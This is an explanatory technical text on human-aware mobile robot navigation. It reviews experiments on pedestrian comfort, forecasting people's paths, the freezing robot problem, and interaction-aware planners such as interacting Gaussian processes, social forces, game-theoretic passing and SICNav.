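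Besides distance and speed, the team measured projected time to collision, which is the distance between robot and person divided by the rate at which it is shrinking. If they are three metres apart and each moves towards the other at 1.4 metres per second, the time to collision is about 1.1 seconds. If the robot moves at 2.8 metres per second instead, the time falls to about 0.7 seconds at the same distance.

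The team compared each measure with the comfort ratings using distance correlation, which detects curved as well as straight-line relationships. It runs from 0 to 1, and in a small sample even unrelated measures score somewhat above 0.

| Measure | Correlation with comfort | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest projected time to collision | 0.269 | Yes |
| Shortest distance | 0.219 | Yes |
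| Robot's speed | 0.214 | Yes |
| Distance when the time to collision was shortest | 0.196 | Yes |
| Sideways distance when passing | 0.167 | No |
| Sharpest curve in the robot's path | 0.107 | No |

Distance has a weak effect on comfort. Comfort rose steeply up to about half a metre and then levelled off. In the 145 trials with complete data, 76% of walkers were comfortable (a rating of 4 or 5) when the robot kept at least one metre away, compared with 58% when it came closer. A planner that treated one metre as the boundary of comfort would therefore often send the robot on a detour around people who didn't mind it coming closer.

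Jafari and colleagues also combined all six measures into one score. When the score predicted comfort, 78% of walkers were comfortable, against 49% when it did not, a better separation than distance alone gave. However, the score was right in only 66% of trials, and guessing "comfortable" every time would have been right in 65.5%, because 95 of the 145 ratings were favourable. The team also tested the score on the data they had used to design it, which tends to overstate a predictor's accuracy.

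The second experiment, reported in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), compared the remote-controlled robot with two automatic planners in 477 trials with 32 people. Both planners use virtual forces that pull the robot towards its goal and push it away from people and walls. The push from people depends on distance in one planner and on projected time to collision in the other. The volunteers match those of the first paper in number, sex, age and attitude to robots, and both papers have the same number of usable remote-controlled trials, so they almost certainly share those trials. The two papers should not count as providing two independent findings about distance.

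The remote-controlled trials give the clearest evidence against relying on distance. How close the robot came did not differ significantly between the two speeds (0.95 metres at the lower and 1.02 at the higher), but average comfort fell from 4.04 at the lower speed to 3.56 at the higher. A cost map of the kind that Sisbot and colleagues built assigns both passes the same cost, because it bases cost on location, not on the robot's speed.

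People rated the planner based on time to collision as more comfortable than the one based on distance, with a median rating of 4 against 3. With that planner, the robot also stayed further away, 0.99 metres against 0.73, and drove more slowly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using time to collision. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026), ten people tried a version that also looked ahead, and the paper describes its gains in comfort as only occasionally visible.

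Distance, speed and time to collision did not fully explain how comfortable people felt. The time-based planner kept about the same distance as the slower remote-controlled robot, moved more slowly and left more time to collision, which should have made it at least as pleasant to meet. But people who experienced both were more comfortable with the remote-controlled robot. They also rated its movement as smoother, with a median of 5 against 4. Jafari and colleagues suspect that smoothness explains the difference in comfort, though they do not know which features of a movement make it seem smooth.

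The timing of a robot's move can affect comfort even at distances where proxemics would predict no discomfort. Shiba and colleagues ran a pilot with ten people to find out when the parcel robot should start moving aside. Participants found six metres uncomfortably close, although that is well inside Hall's public zone. At an ordinary walking pace, a person six metres away meets the robot in 3.3 seconds. Some found the move confusing at ten metres, so the team chose eight. A robot that drove along the side from the start also made some people anxious, because they could not tell whether it would suddenly change course. A cost that depended only on distance, and fell as distance grew, would not have predicted the confusion at ten metres or the anxiety about a robot already at the side.

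All these experiments used willing participants. In the hallway trials, 20 of the 32 volunteers were already familiar with mobile robots, and they trusted them more than people generally do. The average age was 26 in the hallway trials and 25 in the humanoid experiment. The results are weak evidence of how a child or somebody with a walking frame would feel.

### Choosing the weights

A designer has to choose numbers that the experiments do not supply. Sisbot and colleagues described their ranges of two and three metres as estimates to be changed with the context. Two decades later, Jafari and colleagues still chose the points in their combined comfort score by looking at charts of the ratings.

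The choice is awkward because a low weight on discomfort benefits someone other than the person who feels it. The detour in the earlier example adds 1.5 metres. At one metre per second, 200 such detours would add five minutes a day. A delivery company could easily spare that time but has little reason to do so if nobody complains.

Adding up discomfort also hides how it is distributed among people. A path that slightly bothers ten people, at 0.3 each, has the same total as a path that badly startles one person, at 3. Most people would probably not regard the two paths as equally considerate. A designer could limit each person's discomfort as well as the total, but would then need to choose that limit too.

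Cost maps at least make the choice visible. A building manager can ask what w is and have it changed, which is harder with a planner that has no such number. The limits that Gao and colleagues propose are even easier to discuss, because someone who has never seen a cost map can understand "one person in five would stop the robot here". Another option is to estimate the costs from examples of how people behave, although somebody still has to choose the examples.

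A single bubble size also does not suit everyone. Sisbot and colleagues point out that an elderly person may want a robot to stay four metres away, while a curious teenager is happy to have it very near. Their planner distinguishes people who are sitting from people who are standing, and allows for further states such as being asleep, but a robot meeting a stranger has no reliable way to know that person's preferences. A bubble large enough for nearly everybody would leave no room to pass in a corridor 1.6 metres wide, so the robot would wait or turn back for many people who would have been content to let it through. A moderate bubble that grows when somebody steps back or slows down would be a better compromise, if the robot can tell those reactions from ordinary walking.

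Making people more comfortable also tends to slow the robot down. In the second hallway experiment, the more comfortable of the two automatic planners was also the slower one. In pilot tests, operators who could choose the speed slowed down near people so often that the team fixed the speed to keep the comparison fair. A slower robot is not always better for people, since it spends longer in the corridor and may hold up anyone behind it.

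The trade-off between comfort and speed is not fixed, however. The remote-controlled robot at 1.4 metres per second was both faster and more comfortable to meet than the time-based planner. The evidence is modest, since only 16 people experienced both and the difference in comfort was at the usual threshold for significance. If the result holds up, engineers may be able to make a jerky robot more pleasant by smoothing its movement, without slowing it down or keeping it further from people.

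## Predicting people's movements and planning around them

A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers seven metres in five seconds. A cost map that shows only her current position will be out of date by the time a slow robot reaches the point where their paths cross. Predict-then-plan methods first forecast people's paths, assuming the robot has no effect on them, and then plan the robot's path around the forecast.

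### From tracking to planning

A full system of this kind repeats four steps several times a second:

1. It tracks each person's position, speed and direction.
2. It infers where each person is heading.
3. It forecasts where each person will be at a series of moments. Researchers commonly use the last 3.2 seconds of movement to forecast the next 4.8.
4. It plans a path that keeps the robot clear of those positions at those times.

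The last step needs a cost map that changes over time. Suppose a woman and a robot are both heading towards the point where their paths cross. She is seven metres away and walking at 1.4 metres per second, and the robot is 2.5 metres away and moving at 0.5 metres per second, so both will arrive in five seconds. An ordinary cost map puts the discomfort around her present position, so the crossing point looks free. A time-dependent map gives that point a low cost two seconds from now and a high cost five seconds from now. The planner can then have the robot wait two seconds, so that she is nearly three metres past the point when it arrives.

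*Human-Aware Robot Navigation by Long-Term Movement Prediction* describes a household system that forecasts a person's movements from the way people typically go from one object to another. It then plans the robot's path in a time-dependent cost map that also accounts for human comfort. Because forecasts can be wrong, the system updates both the forecast and the map as it observes the person.

### Inferring a destination

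A robot can't see a person's destination, but it can compare the path so far with the paths that would make sense for each possible destination. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into probabilities:

P(g | path) = P(path | g) P(g) / Σₕ P(path | h) P(h)

P(g) is the probability of destination g before the robot has seen the person move, and P(path | g) is how likely the observed path would be if the person were going to g. The sum in the denominator covers every destination h on the list, so the probabilities add up to 1.

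The hard part is estimating P(path | g), the probability that a person heading for goal g takes a particular path. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) assume that people act purposefully and take efficient routes to their destinations. Their model uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer from recorded walks how costly people find different features of their surroundings. It makes a route exponentially less likely as its cost rises. Because the costs are tied to features, the model can still make forecasts after somebody moves the furniture, or in a different building.

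A simplified version that considers only the cheapest routes shows how this works. If a person has walked from A to B, then

P(g | path) ∝ P(g) exp(−[c(A→B) + D(B, g) − D(A, g)])

where c(A→B) is the cost of the path so far and D is the cost of the cheapest route between two places. The expression in square brackets is the detour the person would have made if g were the destination. A person who has gone far out of their way to reach g is probably going somewhere else.

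Suppose a man enters a lobby with a lift and an exit, each 10 metres away, in directions 53 degrees apart. He walks straight towards the lift. Each metre he walks carries a penalty of 1.

| Distance walked | Detour if he wants the exit | Probability of the lift, if both are equally popular | Probability of the lift, if 80% of people use the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 50% | 20% |
| 3 m | 1.5 m | 82% | 54% |
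| 5 m | 3.1 m | 96% | 84% |

The robot can use these probabilities before it is certain where the man is going. Suppose one route to its goal takes 20 seconds and crosses the way to the lift, while another takes 23 seconds and crosses the way to the exit. If the two destinations are equally popular and getting in the man's way counts as six extra seconds, the expected totals at the start are 23 and 26 seconds, so the robot picks the shorter route. After he has walked three metres, the totals are 24.9 and 24.1 seconds, so it picks the longer one.

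Ziebart and colleagues' robot also balanced reaching its goal quickly against disrupting pedestrians. In simulations using recorded walks, it hindered people less for a given travel time than a robot with simpler forecasts of their motion. Mavrogiannis and colleagues criticise this line of work for ignoring how the robot's own movement changes what people do. The simulations could not reveal this weakness because the recorded people could not react to the robot.

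Carmakers face a related problem in predicting where pedestrians at the roadside will go. Rehder and Kloeden (2015) also treat the destination as a hidden variable, but they track it with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the person's movement. Their forecasts also account for the pedestrian's current motion, since someone walking briskly cannot turn on the spot.

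All goal inference depends on people having a destination. If the lobby model includes only the lift and the exit, it will assign one of them to a man looking for a noticeboard, and may give that goal a high probability. Goal inference would also have failed with the museum visitors who stepped in front of RHINO to hear its horn, because they were heading for the robot itself.

### Straight-line and learned forecasts

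The simplest useful forecast skips the destination and assumes that people keep walking as they are:

p(t) = p₀ + vt

where p₀ is the person's position now, v is their velocity and t is the number of seconds ahead. This constant-velocity forecast fails when somebody turns, but most people walking down a corridor don't turn in the next second or two. It needs no training data and almost no computing time.

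Forecasting methods trained on recordings of pedestrians learn patterns that a constant-velocity forecast misses, such as people slowing down near a doorway or parting to let somebody through. However, in earlier tests on recorded pedestrians, constant velocity could do about as well as the best learned methods. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) compared the two on real robots to find out whether a more accurate forecast makes a robot better to work beside.

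Two people and a robot shared a square 3.5 metres on each side. The people built towers from coloured blocks at six small tables around the edge, and the blocks were on opposite sides so that the participants had to keep crossing the room. The robot drove from table to table at no more than 0.3 metres per second, supposedly to monitor their progress. The experiment took place at the University of Michigan, with a slim 24.5-kilogram robot, and at a laboratory in Toulouse, with a 227-kilogram one. Each pair did five trials of about three and a half minutes. The robot's planner stayed the same, and only the forecast changed. The analysis covered 80 people.

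The team measured accuracy by average displacement error, the distance between the forecast and actual positions, averaged over every moment of the forecast.

| Forecast | Assumption about people | Average error in Michigan | Average error in Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The robot does not perceive them | n/a | n/a |
| Static | They stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | They keep their speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
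| Human Scene Transformer | They move like the pedestrians in its training data | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | They help the robot to avoid a collision | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Assuming constant velocity gave the most accurate predictions at both sites. The Human Scene Transformer, a neural network that predicts everyone's movements together and includes the robot in the group, did slightly worse. It was trained on pedestrians in a different setting, and the team deliberately did not adapt it to the small room. Training it on people building towers might have reversed the result.

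As forecasts became more accurate, people and the team as a whole completed slightly fewer goals per second. People also walked more smoothly, but forecast accuracy had no significant relationship with workload or discomfort.

The robot with no forecast reached its tables fastest, and the team got more done with it than with either the transformer or CoHAN. People also moved most smoothly around it, and one person commented that it "seemed more predictable". A robot that never reacts to people is easy to plan around, but leaves them to do all the avoiding. People found the robot with no forecast more uncomfortable than the one with the transformer, which received the most favourable comments.

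Part of the explanation is that average error doesn't measure how a forecast affects the robot's plan. Suppose a woman is four metres from a crossing point, walking at 1.2 metres per second, and the robot needs four seconds to cross and clear her path. One forecast puts her speed at 0.8 metres per second and another at 1.6. Measured at one-second intervals over four seconds, both have an average position error of one metre. The slow forecast predicts that she will arrive in five seconds, so the robot sets off and is still in her path when she arrives after 3.3. The fast forecast predicts that she will arrive in 2.5 seconds, so the robot lets her go first.

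*Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) makes the same argument about self-driving cars, and proposes scoring forecasts by their effect on the task. Stratton and colleagues found in their own data that forecasts with similar average errors varied widely in how well they matched a person's speed and the directness of the person's path.

More accurate forecasts may still be useful. An error of about a metre is nearly a third of the width of the room, and even the best forecast was only about 30 centimetres better than assuming that nobody moved. A forecast accurate to 10 centimetres might have helped a lot. The robots were also slow, and they updated their plans 50 times a second with the simple forecasts but only 20 times with the transformer and eight with CoHAN. Pilot tests suggested that all three rates were fast enough, but the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect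 of a forecast's quality from that of its computing time.

The experiment also showed that a robot's efficiency can inconvenience the people around it. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took less direct paths. In Toulouse, they reported more discomfort when it moved faster and more directly. A forecast only gives the planner people's likely positions, so how much room the robot leaves them still depends on the weights in the cost function.

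### The freezing robot problem

To plan cautiously, a robot needs an estimate of how wrong its forecast might be. The usual approach is to give each predicted position a standard deviation, which grows further into the future because the person has more chances to turn or change speed. If the errors follow a bell curve, the person will be within two standard deviations of the forecast about 95% of the time. A planner can treat the area within that distance as blocked.

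Suppose a woman is walking down the middle of a corridor three metres wide, and the uncertainty about her sideways position grows by 0.3 metres of standard deviation per second:

σ(t) = 0.3t

The band extends two standard deviations to each side, so its width is 4σ, or 1.2t.

| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation | Width of the band | Free floor on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 m | 1.2 m | 0.9 m |
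| 2 | 0.6 m | 2.4 m | 0.3 m |
| 2.5 | 0.75 m | 3.0 m | None |
| 4 | 1.2 m | 4.8 m | None |

After 2.5 seconds, the band of places where the woman might be fills the corridor, and after four it extends past the walls. She takes up only about half a metre, but the planner blocks the whole band. If the robot expects to meet her in four seconds, every path past her looks unsafe, so it stops. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) identified this "freezing robot problem" in existing navigation algorithms. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) also counts unnecessary manoeuvres as freezing, so a robot that keeps backing away from a passable corridor has the same problem.

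As the woman gets closer, the forecast's error has less time to grow, so the band shrinks. A robot 65 centimetres wide will have enough room beside her once they are 1.4 seconds from meeting. If the robot is standing still, she is then about two metres away. The Toyota parcel robot could move only 28 centimetres sideways in that time, which would not get it out of her way if it had stopped in the middle.

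A designer could accept more risk and block only one standard deviation on each side. After four seconds the band would be 2.4 metres wide, leaving 30 centimetres on each side, which is still too little for the robot. The woman would also be outside the band about a third of the time. A better forecast that halved the growth of the uncertainty would give the same 2.4 metres. The robot would then find room for meetings up to 2.8 seconds away instead of 1.4, but in a longer corridor, or with a slower robot, there could again be no room to pass.

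Crowds make planning harder because each person adds to the risk that a path will be blocked. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of blocking a path, independently of the others, and the robot accepts only paths with at least a 95% chance of being clear. With two people, the chance is 0.98², or 96%, so the robot accepts the path. With three people it falls to 94%, and with 30 people it falls to 55%. In a large crowd, the robot may reject every path even though no single person is likely to be in the way.

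Even a perfect forecast of what people would do without the robot can make it freeze. If two friends are walking side by side down a hallway 1.6 metres wide, and the robot is certain they will stay side by side, it has no path. One of them would probably drop behind the other to let it through, as they would for another person. The forecast leaves this out because it treats their path as independent of the robot's.

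In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested planners in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to cross six metres among five to 30 diners. They completed 488 runs over about three months. The dynamic window approach, which reacts to people without forecasting their reactions, failed once the crowd exceeded 0.55 people per square metre, or 11 people in the 20-square-metre test area. A planner that did not account for cooperation between people and the robot behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best one that did. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot for emergencies and probably affected how the crowd moved, though the team tried to keep conditions the same for every planner.

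A robot that ignores cooperation can be dangerous as well as slow. If it enters a crowd when a gap appears and then finds every path blocked, it may have to stop or swerve among people who expected it to keep going.

To avoid getting stuck, a robot can plan for people's cooperation or use forecasts to stay out of places where it would be blocked. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) forecasts pedestrians' paths and uses them to mark a "Potential Freezing Zone" for the robot to avoid. This should work well in a wide hall, where the robot can go around the zone, but in a narrow corridor the zone may cover the only route.

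### The reciprocal dance

A robot can also fail by being too sure of its forecast of where a person will move. In what roboticists call the reciprocal dance, two people meet in a corridor, step aside in the same direction, then both step back and end up face to face again.

A robot that uses constant-velocity forecasts can easily get into a "dance" with a person, in which both repeatedly move to the same side. Suppose it meets a man in the middle of a corridor. It forecasts that he will keep going straight, so it moves towards the window side, but he moves that way too. The robot now forecasts that he will continue along the window side, so it turns back towards the other wall, just as he does. Each forecast is reasonable given what the man has just done, but it is wrong because he is responding to the robot. Mavrogiannis and colleagues attribute the dance to this neglect of people's reactions,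 which leads the robot to surprise a person, who then reacts in a way it did not predict.

A more uncertain forecast would discourage the robot from darting to one side, but it would also widen the blocked band and make the robot more likely to freeze. Updating the plan more often may not help either, since the robot may just change sides more often. The dance ends when one party waits or keeps to a side long enough for the other to notice. A shared custom can prevent it, which is one advantage of the Toyota robot's early move to the left.

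### Predicting a worker's reach

Forecasting works better when a person's next action is easy to guess. For example, a factory worker fitting parts in sequence has only a few places to reach for next, and a reach lasts about a second. In 2015, Przemyslaw Lasota and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an experiment on a robot arm that used this predictability.

Twenty people shared a workspace with a robot arm, which moved without regard to where they were about to reach in one condition and planned around a prediction of the space they would use in the other. With the human-aware planning, the task took about 6% less time, and the person and the robot spent about 20% more time moving at once. The arm also stayed about 15% further away from people on average, and they felt safer and more comfortable with it.

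In the Toulouse trials, faster and more direct robot movement went with more discomfort, whereas Lasota and Shah's participants, who worked with a robot arm, gained both time and comfort. This may be because an arm that crosses a worker's reach makes one of them wait, so avoiding the conflict saves time for both, while a robot that takes the long way around a room saves people time but makes its own trip longer. The participants in the arm experiment also shared a task with the robot, so their next moves were easier to predict than a passer-by's would have been.

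### When people can be treated as independent

Predict-then-plan assumes that the robot's movement will not change where people go. This assumption is nearly always false at close range, but it can be accurate enough when people have no reason to react yet. A robot crossing a large hall behind somebody's back can safely use a constant-velocity forecast, because the person probably won't notice the robot. The forecast must also be short. In the corridor example, the band one second ahead still leaves 90 centimetres on each side.

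How much people react also depends on the robot. Stratton and colleagues scored how much the robot and the people each did to avoid future collisions. Zero means no contribution, and a negative score means moving towards a collision. The robot scored higher than the people at both sites, with 0.183 against 0.024 in Toulouse and 0.032 against −0.041 in Michigan. People in Michigan, where the robot was smaller, often ignored it and reached around it, and it sometimes got stuck in front of a table they needed.

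CoHAN, which assumes people will help make room for the robot, was nearly as accurate as a constant-velocity model with the large robot in Toulouse, but 36 centimetres worse with the small one in Michigan. Planning for people to step aside would therefore have been a mistake with the small robot. People may have yielded to the large one because it was hard to get past. The two groups also differed in age and country, so robot size may not fully explain the difference.

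A robot can check its forecasts while it is running by comparing them with where people actually go. It can drive at its normal speed while the forecasts are accurate, and slow down and leave more room when they aren't. This catches a person who turns unexpectedly, but it can miss someone who accommodates the robot. For example, when a woman stops to let the robot pass, the tracker records zero velocity and the robot predicts that she will stay where she is. That forecast is accurate for as long as she waits, even though she stopped because of the robot.

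## Planning for how people react to the robot

Interaction-aware planning uses a model of how people will respond to the robot's movement. For example, it can allow for the possibility that someone who has stopped will start walking again once the robot has gone.

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause argued in 2010 that robots need such a model because better forecasts of individual people cannot stop a robot from freezing. People get through dense crowds because they make room for one another. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows a recording of pedestrians walking shoulder to shoulder who open a gap when somebody comes the other way. A forecast of their movement that ignores the newcomer would not include that gap.

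Trautman treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts how the robot and the people will all adjust to one another. He rejects another approach, which assumes that people will adapt to whatever path the robot picks, because it supposes that the robot can control the crowd. That would make the robot "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous.

### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman and Krause's method is called interacting Gaussian processes, or IGP. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case over the paths a person might take. The planner works as follows:

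1. It forecasts each person's path separately, based on their movement so far and on how people usually walk, which is mostly straight with mild curves. If it knows a person's destination, it treats that as an observation of where the path ends.
2. It makes the same kind of forecast for the robot, using the robot's own goal.
3. It draws a path for everybody at random from these forecasts, many times over, and gives each combination a weight. Combinations in which two parties come too close get a low weight.
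4. It picks the most probable combination, and the robot takes the first step of its own path in it.
5. It repeats the process with new observations, about ten times a second in the later trials.

In symbols, the probability of a combination of paths f, given the observations z, is

p(f_robot, f₁, …, fₙ | z) ∝ ψ × p(f_robot | z) × p(f₁ | z) × … × p(fₙ | z)

The weight ψ multiplies together one factor for every pair at every moment:

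1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they need and α sets how strongly closeness counts. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same spot, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.87 at 2h. Trautman based h on how close pedestrians came to each other.

Suppose a robot meets two friends side by side in a narrow hallway. On their own, they would have an 80% probability of staying side by side and a 20% probability of walking in single file. The robot's forecast for itself, which reflects its goal, is 90% for driving on and 10% for waiting. If driving into the pair has a weight of 0.01 and every other outcome has a weight of 1, the probabilities are as follows.

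| Friends | Robot | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Drives on | 72% | 3% |
| Side by side | Waits | 8% | 28% |
| Single file | Drives on | 18% | 63% |
| Single file | Waits | 2% | 7% |

IGP picks the combination of paths in which the friends fall into single file and the robot drives on. A planner that fixed the friends' most likely path first would predict that they walk side by side and make the robot wait.

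The result depends on how strongly the robot's own forecast favors driving on. If that forecast gave equal odds to driving on and waiting, the most probable combination, at 66%, would be the friends side by side and the robot waiting. The friends are equally willing to move in both cases. Treating the robot as an equal member of the crowd therefore does not fully remove the danger that it will expect people to yield because its own forecast favors driving on.

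Trautman first tested the method on recordings of a crowd outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten scenes, the planner was given the start and goal of a real pedestrian for whom others had made room. Its paths averaged 370 pixels in the video, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that did not model cooperation and usually went around the outside of the crowd. IGP could predict the gaps, but because the people were recorded, the test could not show whether they would make room for a robot.

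### The cafeteria trials

Trautman and colleagues tested that with live diners in the California Institute of Technology's cafeteria, comparing five ways of driving the robot across the room. IGP controlled the robot in 89 of the 488 runs, and a version that also allowed for several possible destinations, such as the pizza counter and the soda fountain, controlled it in 108. A planner that forecast destinations equally well but assumed no cooperation was used in 126. In another 80 runs the robot drove straight ahead at the fastest speed it judged safe, and in the remaining 85 one of six people steered it by remote control.

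Diners had to notice the robot before they could make room for it. The original design, a low base with a camera on a pole, was almost invisible in crowds of more than 0.3 people per square metre. So the team gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a sun hat, and a tablet for a face.

A run counted as unsafe if the operator had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of an obstacle and a collision seemed imminent. The team published the counts by crowd density. Grouping them into three levels shows how much the result depended on the crowd.

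| Unsafe runs | No cooperation | IGP | IGP with several destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least crowded | 17 of 52 (33%) | 3 of 55 (5%) | 8 of 74 (11%) |
| Middle | 48 of 58 (83%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| Most crowded, above about 0.8 people per square metre | 15 of 16 (94%) | 11 of 14 (79%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| All | 80 of 126 (63%) | 25 of 89 (28%) | 21 of 108 (19%) |

The finding that ignoring cooperation made the robot unsafe more than three times as often comes from overall rates of 63% and 19%. However, the cooperative planner with several destinations did more than two thirds of its runs in the lightest crowds, compared with fewer than half for the planner without cooperation. If both had faced the same mix of crowds, the cooperative planner's rate would have been about 30%, and the ratio about two to one. That is still a large difference, and it is clearest at middle densities.

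Modelling cooperation also seems to matter more than knowing where people are going. Plain IGP, which models cooperation but does not consider several destinations, was safer at every level of crowding than the planner that considered several destinations but left out cooperation.

The safety figures are harder to interpret for two reasons. First, Trautman himself decided when to stop the robot, and he knew which planner was running. Second, many of the unsafe runs with the noncooperative planner involved walls. Because that planner found no path through the diners, the robot moved slowly along the edge of the room, where it could not steer precisely enough. Those runs show that the planner failed, but not that it endangered diners as often as the unsafe runs suggest.

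Trautman and colleagues also report that their best planner performed comparably with human drivers at densities near one person per square metre. This can only refer to travel time in the runs it completed, because all five of its runs in the densest crowds were unsafe, while the human drivers never needed an emergency stop. The team did not measure how far diners went out of their way, so we cannot tell from the trials how much room people gave the robot.

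### Social forces

An older model of cooperation comes from the study of crowds. In 1995, Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár described pedestrians as if one force pulled each person towards their destination and other forces pushed them away from walls and from each other. People in this model react to others' current positions without predicting their next moves.

The version in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* gives the push from one person as

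F = α exp(−d / β)

where d is the distance, α the strength of the push and β how far it reaches. The pull towards the goal is m(v* − v)/τ, where m is mass, v* is the velocity the walker would like to have, v is the actual velocity and τ is how quickly the walker corrects the difference.

Robots can use these equations to steer, as the ones in the hallway trials did. To be interaction-aware, a robot must also use the equations to predict how the people around it will move, including the effect of the push they feel from the robot.

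Social forces do not prevent freezing by themselves. In the hallway robot's software, the desired speed falls as the pushes add up:

v* = v_max exp(−S / σ)

S is the sum of the strengths of all the pushes, and σ sets how quickly the speed drops as S grows. With the paper's settings, and ignoring walls, one person two metres away lowers the desired speed from 2 metres per second to about 1.3. Five people at that distance lower it to 0.2, and ten bring the robot almost to a halt. The directions of the pushes do not affect S, so people behind the robot slow it as much as people in front.

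In *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) also model everyone's future paths jointly. They object that hand-written rules based on closeness capture only simple interactions and generalise poorly to complex crowds. This objection applies to IGP, because its weight ψ depends only on distance and has no term for someone slowing down to let a pushchair through.

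### The choice of passing side

Social forces and IGP both make it unlikely that two people will walk into each other, but neither necessarily determines who goes which way. If a robot and a woman are exactly face to face, the modelled repulsion pushes each straight back and favours neither left nor right. Game theory deals directly with choices like this, where each party's best option depends on what the other does.

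Suppose the robot and the woman each keep to their own left or their own right. They pass if they choose the same, but otherwise they block each other and lose four seconds. The robot's next turn is on its right, so it loses one second by keeping left. The woman's next turn is on her left, so she loses one second by keeping right. The table gives the seconds lost by the robot, then by the woman.

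| | Woman keeps left | Woman keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps left | 1, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Robot keeps right | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria. The robot prefers the right and the woman prefers the left, and nothing in the table favors one equilibrium over the other.

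In another equilibrium, both choose at random, with the robot keeping right four times in seven and the woman keeping left four times in seven. They block each other just over half the time and lose an average of 2.3 seconds each, more than either would lose by always giving in to the other's preference.

A passing convention solves the problem because both the robot and the person know which equilibrium to expect. The robot should follow the convention even when it would otherwise choose the other side. If 80% of people keep left, the robot loses an average of 1.6 seconds by keeping left and 3.2 by keeping right. With these delays, keeping left is better for the robot when more than 57% of people do so. In a building where visitors come from countries with different customs, the split may be too even for a fixed rule, and the robot would do better to watch which way each person begins to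 move.

Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe planners that treat the whole crowd as such a game. Turnwald and Wollherr's planner searches for Nash equilibria in which nobody collides, while Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' planner treats movement as a game that unfolds continuously. These methods allow for people pursuing their own interests, whereas IGP relies on cooperation. But the planners need an estimate of what each person wants, and they work only if the people settle on the equilibrium the robot has found.

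### Planning in passing orders

Topological planners describe a crowd by who passes whom on which side. Two paths that differ by 20 centimetres count as the same if the robot goes to the left of the same people on both. Mavrogiannis and colleagues have represented these patterns as braids, which describe mathematically how strands cross over one another. Each person's path over time is a strand, and each crossing records who went in front.

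These planners assume that people will cooperate with a passing order once they recognise it, and leave the exact steps to them. The robot can therefore focus on choosing a side early and keeping to it. The difficulty is that if the robot can pass each person on either side, the number of options doubles with each person, from two for one person to 32 for five and more than a thousand for ten, although walls and groups rule many of them out.

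Mavrogiannis and other colleagues tested a related planner, Social Momentum, which picks movements that make the robot's passing side clearer to each person nearby. In a laboratory study with 105 people, they compared it with a standard collision-avoidance method and with a robot that a person drove by remote control. People near the Social Momentum robot walked with little acceleration, a sign that they did not have to swerve or brake sharply, and they perceived the robot much as they did the remote-controlled one. People in a station might pay less attention to the robot's signals than study participants, who know they are there to walk around a robot.

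### A model of the person's choice inside the robot's plan

Another approach calculates people's reactions as part of the search for the robot's path. Samavi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *SICNav*, model each person as someone who follows optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, a method that engineers originally designed for groups of robots. An ORCA walker chooses the velocity v closest to the one they want, v_want, subject to a speed limit and one rule for each neighbour:

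minimise |v − v_want|², subject to |v| ≤ v_max and n · v ≥ ρ

The direction n and the number ρ come from the positions and velocities of the two parties. Together they rule out velocities that would lead to a collision within, say, two seconds, assuming both parties do their share to avoid it.

Suppose a woman wants to walk straight ahead at 1.4 metres per second, but an approaching robot restricts her to velocities that take her right at 0.2 metres per second or more. The model predicts that she will keep her forward speed and drift right at 0.2 metres per second. If the robot plans to move over earlier, the constraint may no longer affect her, in which case the model predicts that she will walk straight on.

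SICNav includes one of these small problems for each person in the robot's larger planning problem. The robot looks for the best path to its goal that avoids everyone, and each person's predicted position depends on the path the robot is considering. Searching the two levels in turn would be slow, so the planner replaces each person's problem with the equations its solution must satisfy, then solves everything at once. In simulation, the robot sometimes waited for a person to pass and sometimes caused one to move out of the way.

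Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, took a 20-kilogram robot onto a university campus in Munich. It drove 6.73 kilometres in an hour and 52 minutes, replanning ten times a second, and the operators had to take over 49 times.

| Area | Distance | Takeovers | Distance per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 0.96 km | 2 | 480 m |
| Campus centre | 3.75 km | 20 | 188 m |
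| Pavements | 2.02 km | 27 | 75 m |

The team says the takeover rate was high on the pavements because the robot could not detect steps going down and sometimes drove towards the kerb. The takeovers are therefore a poor measure of how well it dealt with people. The robot also detected only two or three people at a time on average, far fewer than in the cafeteria at lunchtime. The preliminary results include no comparison with another planner.

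To keep the calculation fast enough, the robot modelled the reactions of only the two people it was likely to meet soonest. It treated everyone else as a fixed obstacle, which in a dense crowd would be most people.

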